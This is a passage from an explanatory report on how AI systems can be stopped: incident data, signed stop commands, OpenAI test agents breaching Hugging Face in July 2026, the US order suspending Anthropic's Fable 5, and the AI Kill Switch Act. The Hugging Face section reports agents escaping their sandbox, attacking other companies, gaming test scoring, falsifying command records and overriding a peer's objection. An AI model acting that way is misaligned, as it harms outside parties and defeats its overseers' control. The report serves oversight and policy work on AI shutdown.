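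A sudden disconnection can also harm people who have nothing to do with the AI system. In the July 2026 event, the first data centres to disconnect removed 2,970 megawatts of demand from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect, according to PJM. The grid kept running, but its operator is now considering stricter rules for such customers, Utility Dive reports. A utility that deliberately cut off several large data centres would need to lower their demand in stages, which would take longer.

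A power cut also requires officials to know which building to disconnect. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an escaped system could run at many more sites, which are smaller and harder to spot. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up at another site faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

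### What has stopped AI systems so far

The hotel and the escaped agent are hypothetical. To find out what happens in practice, Perez studied 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified every entry under the same written rules. Perez settled their disagreements using a procedure fixed in advance and removed 187 cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

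In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A stop counted only if it interrupted the harm, so it did not count when a shopping mall withdrew its security robots a few days after one had collided with a small child.

Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Private organisations withdrew or suspended a system in 76 cases, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began producing racist posts. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41, while platforms or cloud companies cut off access in 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, accounted for the remaining 32.

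In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. Perez divided these into cases that lacked the legal or institutional authority to use existing means and cases that lacked the technology itself, which correspond to gaps in stop authority and stop capacity.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
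|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, is an example of missing authority. American courts kept using it for years despite evidence of inaccuracy and racial bias, because no institution had the job of suspending it. A 2016 crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot is an example of missing technology. The car drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky.

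The database collects things that went wrong and were reported, so it is less likely to include cases where a stop prevented harm. The overall figure of 80% therefore does not mean that four in five dangerous AI systems run unchecked.

The classifications are also uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Judging from Perez's reliability scores, they would have agreed by chance in about 63% and 41% of cases, because most incidents fall into one category. Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed and changed five, so two models can evidently make the same mistake, much as Bybit's signers did.

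The split between missing authority and missing technology depends heavily on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and similar material spread through platforms as cases of missing authority, although reliable screening for such material is not technically feasible either. If 190 of the 506 authority cases were reclassified as missing technology, the two categories would be equal. The finding on physical harm depends less on this decision, but it rests on only 64 cases, and 18 of the 51 that lacked technology involved chatbots and similar systems.

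Agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, also lacked the technology in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30, 23 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, so the study is better evidence about self-driving cars than about an agent like the hotel's.

### Checking who sent the stop command

One response to these gaps is to give more parties the means to stop an agent, but each added party is another that an impostor can imitate. In a documented case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights because a stranger told it to. The stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's, and the agent relied on that name and the tone of the conversation.

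A safer system would check that the command came from the stated sender, for example with a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It would then check whether that sender has authority to order the action. Perez argues that both checks and the stop mechanism should operate independently of the agent, so that it can neither decide whether a valid command applies to it nor disable the mechanism. The keys should also be kept off any computer the agent can reach.

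The shutdown was probably the least harmful of the impostor's three commands. A hotel that loses its towel agent for an hour can order by telephone, but a stranger with administrator rights can use the agent for other purposes. It therefore makes sense to require less proof for a short pause than for deleting files, transferring control or restarting. This would be a poor rule for an agent that controls a chemical plant, where even a pause can be dangerous.

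Signatures do not help if someone steals a key. Suppose six parties each hold a key that can stop the agent, and each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that at least one is stolen that year is about 5.9%. Requiring two keys cuts the chance of a forged stop to about 0.15%, but a genuine stop must then wait for a second party. Limiting what each key can do avoids that delay. The supplier's key might close only the supplier account, and the cloud company's key might stop only the server. A thief with one key could then cause only a limited interruption, and each party could still stop its own part immediately.

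### Conficker and cooperation without compulsion

Dividing shutdown authority among independent parties works well when one of them can stop the harm alone. When several must act, someone has to coordinate them, and often nobody can compel them. The people who fought Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in November 2008, faced this problem. Infected computers looked for instructions at internet addresses that kept changing, so the defenders needed help from the organisations that register such addresses.

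Antivirus companies, domain registries, registrars and service providers joined the effort. Perez credits ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, with convening them. One participant recalled that the group could not compel its members, who would have left if it had tried.

Such a group can start work without waiting for a court in every country, and its members have technical knowledge that a court lacks. But when a stop requires every member to act, any one of them can prevent it by refusing or failing to act in time. If 100 registries must each block an address, and each independently has a 99% chance of doing so in time, all of them succeed only about 37% of the time. The fifth rung of the Brown ladder has the same weakness, since one missed connection can keep a facility online.

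Conficker's opponents all wanted to stop the worm, but the companies behind an AI agent may disagree about whether it is doing anything wrong, and some of them earn money while it runs. Perez therefore proposes an interruption plan, in place before the agent goes into use, that would bind every party needed to stop it. For the hotel, this could be a page attached to its contracts that lists night contacts at the supplier, the cloud company and the AI developer, the connection to close first, and the person who checks that the orders have stopped.

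## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: who noticed and who could stop it

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, fought off an intrusion without knowing that it came from AI agents OpenAI was testing. OpenAI could have ended the tests, but did not know its agents had broken into another company. Conficker's opponents, by contrast, knew that they were all fighting the same worm.

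The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities. The test environment was meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they hoped to learn how to fool the test's scoring.

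### What each company knew

This timeline combines OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, METR's findings and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | Agents | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Use a message board and reach the internet | An internal team notices | |
| 27 June | Scan the research network | Links an alert to ExploitGym and lets the test run | |
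| 4–7 July | Overload a shared server | Finds the server compromised, rebuilds it and resumes testing | |
| 11 July | Extract internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 and run commands there from 16:07 | | |
| 12 July | Many stop at once at about 01:30 | | |
| 13 July | Lose access to Hugging Face | | Locks the agents out |
| 16 July | | | Discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
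| 19 July | Gain control of an OpenAI research cluster | Gets an alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | | Finds stolen Hugging Face keys and makes contact | Confirms that the keys match |

Hugging Face could see what was happening on its own servers. Its alert system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion by connecting several of them. The company cancelled stolen keys, closed the flaws and rebuilt its machines. But on 16 July it still did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone can download.

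The agents had also taken over an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company, and used it to reach Hugging Face. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face ran that application, so Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to have the agents locked out of it.

OpenAI had the most power to stop the agents because it ran them. It also had the best evidence, since it kept records of their actions and of their *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It already monitored such reasoning with software in much of its other work, but not in these tests.

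### When the agents stopped

Neither OpenAI nor METR gives a time at which the last agent stopped. The largest known stop, which did the most to slow the attack, came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents stopped together. All eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR suspects that an outside process killed the agents, because so many stopped at once and none had mentioned a shared budget running out, but it did not confirm this. The stop may therefore have been accidental.

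Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, but they kept running. One misread an error message as a sign that the server was overloaded and planned to wait until it recovered. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. Shutting down the research model that drove most of the attack took longer. OpenAI's staff reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version that staff had since found.

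The agents could also hold one another back. They posted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP on the message board, and some refused to take part. But over 90% of the 533 agents active there at the time quickly joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because Hugging Face was outside its task. It resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, although nobody had given that second agent authority to lift the objection.

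### Where the time went

| Delay | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Some time before the lockout on 13 July | 8 days 7 hours after the intrusion began |
| Attributing | Learned the source through OpenAI on 20 July | 12 to 36 hours after its alert |
| Contacting | Modal on 13 July, the public on 16 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the keys |
| Deciding and executing | Lockout at least 44 hours after the intrusion began, including the time to notice | 5 hours 34 minutes from the alert to the first stops |

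Most of OpenAI's delay came before it noticed the break-in. Its alert came 199 hours after data was first extracted from Hugging Face, and its first stops came at about 205 hours. Perez writes that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later, which is correct counting from Hugging Face's public disclosure, but it took a week from the lockout.

The five and a half hours between alert and action still mattered, because in that time agents used stolen keys to read 956 secrets, such as passwords, from OpenAI's own store at 14:43, and one created an administrator account at 16:48. The alert had reached OpenAI at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where it is based. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July had also come at weekends, and the agents' main advance through Hugging Face took place on a Saturday and Sunday. Neither company blames the weekend, but Hugging Face has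 since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

OpenAI had also noticed the incidents that led up to the attack, but chose to continue testing or to pause it only briefly. On 27 June its responders recognised that agents in an ExploitGym test were using a shared server as a message board and as a way into the network, and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the server. They took it offline, but the leaders handling that incident did not realise that agents had been communicating through it. Rebuilding the server unintentionally erased the messages, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after fixing the flaws it knew about. Agents regained internet access about three hours after the start of the first runs that METR examined.

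This resembles the restarts at Marshall, where stopping the pipeline had cleared the leak alarm. OpenAI had better grounds for restarting than Enbridge did, because OpenAI had found and repaired a real fault. But the repair did not address why the agents had attacked the server or how they had worked together. Keeping ExploitGym stopped until somebody could answer those questions would probably have prevented the break-in.

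### What a shared channel could have saved

The first contact between the companies did not help. OpenAI asked whether the intrusion had affected its data, as any customer might. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does.

The second contact revealed the source of the break-in almost by chance. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel keys that OpenAI's investigators had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had also found. If Hugging Face already had the server's name on 17 July, comparing evidence that day would have revealed the source three days sooner. OpenAI could then have stopped the tests before agents took over its research cluster.

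A shared incident record could make such a comparison routine. Hugging Face might have opened a numbered record on 13 July and sent it to the security staff on duty at the main AI developers and cloud companies. The record would have listed times, server names, the storage account and fingerprints of the stolen keys, which are codes that let two companies match a key without revealing it. Each recipient could have searched its own logs for these details. If every later message had quoted the record's number, a customer's question and a request to cancel keys would have reached the same investigators.

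The channel could have saved at most the week between the lockout and the match. It could not have prevented the break-in, because the record would have started only after Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. The channel would also need to check who was using it, since an attacker who could read the record would learn what the defenders knew, and a false report could stop someone's legitimate work.

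### OpenAI's new procedures

OpenAI now requires software to monitor the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools during training or testing. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software finds worrying activity. The most severe alerts page staff who are allowed to end the experiment, at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

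eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the last step as an immediate halt. OpenAI's own wording puts a duty on its staff, who could still fail to carry it out. The company is therefore also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page soon, which would make permission to run expire when the responders are silent.

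On 19 July, the 30-minute window would have closed at about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. But staff linked that alert to ExploitGym only later, so at 12:33 they might not have known which tests to pause. OpenAI is building a tool to halt tests across the company by type of task, agent or workload, which would let responders stop a whole group while they look for the source.

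OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI ran this check knowing what to look for, and it had improved its monitors with hindsight for the investigation, so the result is weaker evidence about how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar kind of misconduct.

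The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It said on 26 August that its final aim was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI had told two House Democrats its engineers were developing automated shutdown capabilities.

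### The case for automatic stops

Speed is the best argument for them, because the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. People who have to wake up, read logs and find a colleague may need much of that time just to understand an alert.

Stopping a test also costs little compared with stopping a chemical plant or a train in a tunnel. As an invented example, suppose one severe alert in 200 is real and each needless pause costs $50,000 in lost computing and staff time. Pausing on every alert then costs about $10 million in false alarms for each real incident. If a pause would prevent the incident, the policy is worthwhile when an incident would do more than $10 million of harm.

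Automatic rules can stop the wrong people, though. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face had to run a downloadable model on its own computers instead. A similar false alarm in a shutdown system could interrupt someone who was using a model to fight an intrusion.

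The agents might also disable or deceive an automatic stop. The secrets they read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of a command or its result, though all of these were small tests. OpenAI replies that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see. The agents did not seem interested in disguising their chain of thought, so a monitor that reads it would have had a second source of evidence. A shutdown system should use both the logs and the chain of thought.

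### Why the developer should not set the conditions alone

Someone must define what counts as severe before an automatic stop can work. A developer has reason to set that threshold too high, because it pays for every needless pause while others bear much of the harm from a missed incident. Suppose the incident in the example above does $20 million of harm, of which the developer bears $5 million. Pausing on every alert is then worthwhile for society as a whole but not for the developer. Lawsuits and lost trust would increase the developer's share of the harm, but OpenAI's decision of 27 June suggests that a company can also misjudge a risk to itself.

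Outsiders have little independent evidence about the new conditions. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, took no payment apart from free use of its models for the analysis, and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded from the investigation the effectiveness of its safeguards, its response to the incident and its planned remedies. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. This is a useful check on managers, but it doesn't give Hugging Face an independent one.

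There is a good argument for keeping some details of the shutdown rules private. Agents in this incident read the published ExploitGym paper and spent days trying to fool a check it described, which OpenAI had not installed. Agents could study published shutdown thresholds in the same way. OpenAI's engineers also know better than outsiders which alerts are usually harmless, and they need to adjust the rules quickly as models change.

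Confidential review would meet both concerns. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent, and an enforceable right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence on which a stop depends. With that access, an evaluator could test the thresholds on past and staged incidents without making the thresholds public.

Perez also asks whose knowledge should count in a decision to stop. On 13 July Hugging Face knew more about the harm than anyone at OpenAI, but had no part in OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI could treat a verified report from an affected company as a severe alert, giving its staff 30 minutes to either show that their agents were not responsible or pause them. Hugging Face would then not need its own switch to stop OpenAI's tests. A mistaken or hostile company could misuse such a switch.

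## Government orders to stop an AI model

Hugging Face could not order OpenAI to end its tests, but governments can sometimes give such orders. In June 2026, a month before the break-in, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its two newest Claude models offline worldwide. No American law gave officials the power to stop a running AI system, so they used a law written for exports.

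### Three days online

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that officials knew the release date and did not object.

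That report, Anthropic's statement and the company's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), give the following sequence. Times are US Eastern.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
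| 12 June, 13:00 | A government caller gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 17:21 | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 22:00 | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Only one source, at Anthropic, reported the 90-minute deadline. It passed at 14:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived, and the models were still running. Anthropic shut them down only after it received the written order. The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before the company gave any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top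 AI models* (2026).

The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The Commerce Department had the authority to order the cutoff, assuming the letter was lawful, but it could not disconnect users itself, so the order's reach depended on what Anthropic was technically able to do.

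### The government's grounds and Anthropic's objections

Officials explained the order mostly by speaking anonymously to reporters. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists three reported reasons: the warning from Amazon, concern about unauthorised Chinese access, and fears about cybersecurity. Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called officials.

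Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the organisation was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing a threat. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes a related fear.

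Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It also argued that no developer could make a model impossible to trick, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic nevertheless accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

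The later evidence favours Anthropic on the bypass. Every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic ran this test itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it showed Amazon's report, also thought the response was out of proportion. The blogger thezvi reports in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the supposed bypass consisted of asking the model to "fix this code". The government has published no technical finding of its own. The government's worry about Chinese access is harder to assess because it did not depend on the bypass.

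The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. An official said the company made the wrong choice at every decision, and another person familiar with the government's thinking said a pause or a fix would have prevented the order. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. thezvi, who considers the order foolish, still thinks the company should have taken Fable down when asked. A voluntary pause of a day or two might have done much less harm than the eighteen days that followed.

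### How the models came back

The Commerce Department now had restart authority but had published no conditions for using it. On 18 June a letter from Congress asked the department what criteria it would apply and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing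 a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

This restart was more careful than the ones at Marshall, where Enbridge pumped oil back into a broken pipe without sending anyone to inspect it. Anthropic repaired the reported fault, and the department's AI testing centre tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the centre found both extraordinarily strong, which makes it unclear why the old ones had justified a shutdown.

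The settlement set no rule for future cases. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that private letters ended the dispute without any published standard for what had triggered the stop or what had satisfied the government. Companies may disclose fewer weaknesses if doing so leads to a recall. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work beside its evaluators and a share of computing power. These commitments may be sensible, but Anthropic made them while the government still controlled whether the company could sell its best products.

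### An export rule used as a stop button

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, and the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is why the letter covered Anthropic's own employees.

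It is unsettled whether the law covers a chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that the law was written for separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, while anyone can call an online model from anywhere at any time. Users receive the model's answers without receiving the model. An essay for the Harvard Law Review expresses doubt that access counts as a release of the model merely because someone could use those answers to train a copy. No court ruled on the law's coverage of chatbots before the controls ended.

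An executive order from the same month does not fill the gap. It sets up a voluntary framework for government access to new models before release and, as Perez notes, states that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing. Officials can still get results without an order, as they did later in June when OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model, under protest, at the government's request.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

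On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would create an explicit government power to order an AI model stopped. Its introduction came two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the sponsor's copy is dated 13 July, so the drafting began before that disclosure.

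The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, valued at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. Read literally, the revenue test could miss a new model. Fable 5 did not exist in 2025 and so had no revenue that year, which means it might have fallen outside the law in the months after its release, when its behaviour was least familiar. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close this gap when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and every year afterwards.

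Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. In writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk that a stop would disrupt critical infrastructure. Suspending particular accounts would allow a more precise stop than the one in June, but only if the company knew which accounts to suspend, and nothing in the list would have helped Anthropic identify which users were foreign.

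The Secretary could order a stop only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
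- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission.

Three of the four require no deaths or damage, so officials would not always have to wait for a disaster. But neither of the summer's two emergencies clearly fits. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but they were testing it, and it was following their instructions. The Hugging Face attack began inside an OpenAI test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The bill exempts red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached the open internet. But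 the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define. A better exemption would end as soon as a system under test affects anyone outside the test.

### Consultation without a veto

The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, and "in consultation with" the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Consultation does not require agreement, so the Secretary could order the stop even if both objected. Neither of them could order a stop under the bill if the Secretary declined.

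Consultation could still cause delay. The bill sets no deadline for a reply and does not say what happens if nobody can reach one of the officials at five on a Sunday morning, when OpenAI's alert arrived in July. A company might argue in court that an order given without consultation was invalid. A clause counting an hour without a reply as a completed consultation would prevent this. The other two officials could still share what they know, such as intelligence that a rival state had staged the incident.

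The bill would also leave the export-control law in place. Commerce could then keep a model offline by requiring a licence, and Homeland Security could do so by declaring an incident. Either agency could stop the model on its own, but the model could return fully only when both had lifted their orders. Adding a second agency makes a mistaken stop more likely, as it does in any group whose members can each act alone. The bill has no rule for which agency prevails if one wants the model back in use, perhaps to defend hospitals against an attack, and the other does not.

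A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means and report to Congress. Perez highlights the duty to preserve weights and records, which no other proposal in his survey contains. OpenAI accidentally erased its agents' messages in July, which shows why such a duty matters.

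Fines reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and a hearing. The larger fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more than that from a model would lose more by obeying than by paying. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would probably worry such a company more than the fine. In the EU, by contrast, a provider that ignores a European Commission request to withdraw a general-purpose model faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

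The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force during reconsideration. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill gives no appeal to customers who depend on the model. The bill also sets no expiry date for the order and no conditions for restarting the model, the same omission that left Anthropic negotiating in June.

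At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. A separate bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own substantive duties in those areas. Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from going further.

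### What other governments can order

Perez's survey found binding stop requirements in only seven of forty instruments. Only three apply to an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, an older South Korean law on information systems, and Vietnam's AI law. Others let officials suspend a service or order a company to correct a violation. None of the instruments in force covers the servers, chips or power supply that a system runs on.

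| Law | Who can stop or order a stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseer, deployer and provider, then a national authority | Risk or breach, depending on who acts |
| South Korea, informatisation act | Head of any central government agency, by request | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam, AI law | Developer or provider, and the responsible state agency | Serious incident |
| China, 2023 generative AI rules | Several regulators | Serious violation, or refusal to correct one |
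| California, SB 53 | Nobody; developers must report | Critical safety incident |

The EU Act divides powers over what it calls high-risk systems among several parties. Suppose a hospital uses such a system to sort emergency patients, and a nurse responsible for overseeing it notices that it ranks heart attacks too low. The nurse can interrupt it with a stop function that the provider must build in. The hospital must suspend its own use and inform the provider first, then the national authority. The provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. If the provider fails to do so within the time allowed, which can be up to fifteen working days, the authority can restrict or recall the system.

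The nurse and the hospital know most about the fault but can stop only their own copy, while other hospitals keep using theirs. The provider can reach every copy. The authority can order the system off the market but cannot press the stop button that the Act requires. Perez adds that a company that puts its own name on another firm's system takes over the provider's duties, even if the original developer still runs the model, so the duty to act can move to a party less able to stop the system. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

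South Korea's law is faster on paper. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Any one agency head can act without the others' approval. But the law does not specify which agency should act, which could lead each to wait for another, as the platform managers near Piper Alpha waited for Aberdeen. The good-cause exception also gives the recipient a limited veto. The science minister can only recommend that developers install a shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to use one that it never built. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

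Vietnam's law comes closest to matching companies' duties with state powers. After a serious incident, the developers and providers of an AI system must fix, suspend or recall it, and the state agency can require a suspension without waiting for them to fail to act. The law took effect only in March 2026, so there is little experience of how it works.

California requires developers to report certain dangerous incidents, including a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law gives that authority no power to stop the model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Britain had no binding AI statute in July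 2026.

### Who should decide

Participants in the American debate disagree about what standard of proof the government should have to meet before stopping a dangerous model, which official should decide, and how to prevent misuse of the power. Few argue that the government should have no such power.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein considers the June order's legal basis plausible and its facts murky. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the argument that the government has enormous power over advanced models but no coherent rules on when to use it. Anthropic and the officials disagreed about how dangerous the same bypass was, and no independent technical standard existed to settle the question.

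Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four questions: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score close to zero on the first question because weaker models could do the same. Officials could cite a published score, and companies could dispute it. But the companies drafting the scale also sell the models, so an independent body should set the threshold for a stop.

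Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that calls for kill switches leave three things dangerously unclear: who activates the switch, what it shuts off and when that is justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who activates it. As for what is shut off, the bill covers the model and access to it, but a program that already has the model's instructions could keep running on another company's server. As for when a shutdown is justified, the bill defines the incidents but requires only that the response be "proportionate" to their nature and immediacy.

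*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) objects to the lack of intermediate measures. In June, these could have included blocking the one technique, pausing only cybersecurity requests, or allowing access only to customers whose identity Anthropic had already verified. Blocking the technique eventually resolved the problem to the government's satisfaction. The milder steps in H.R. 9917 would help fill this gap, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider them when writing the rules.

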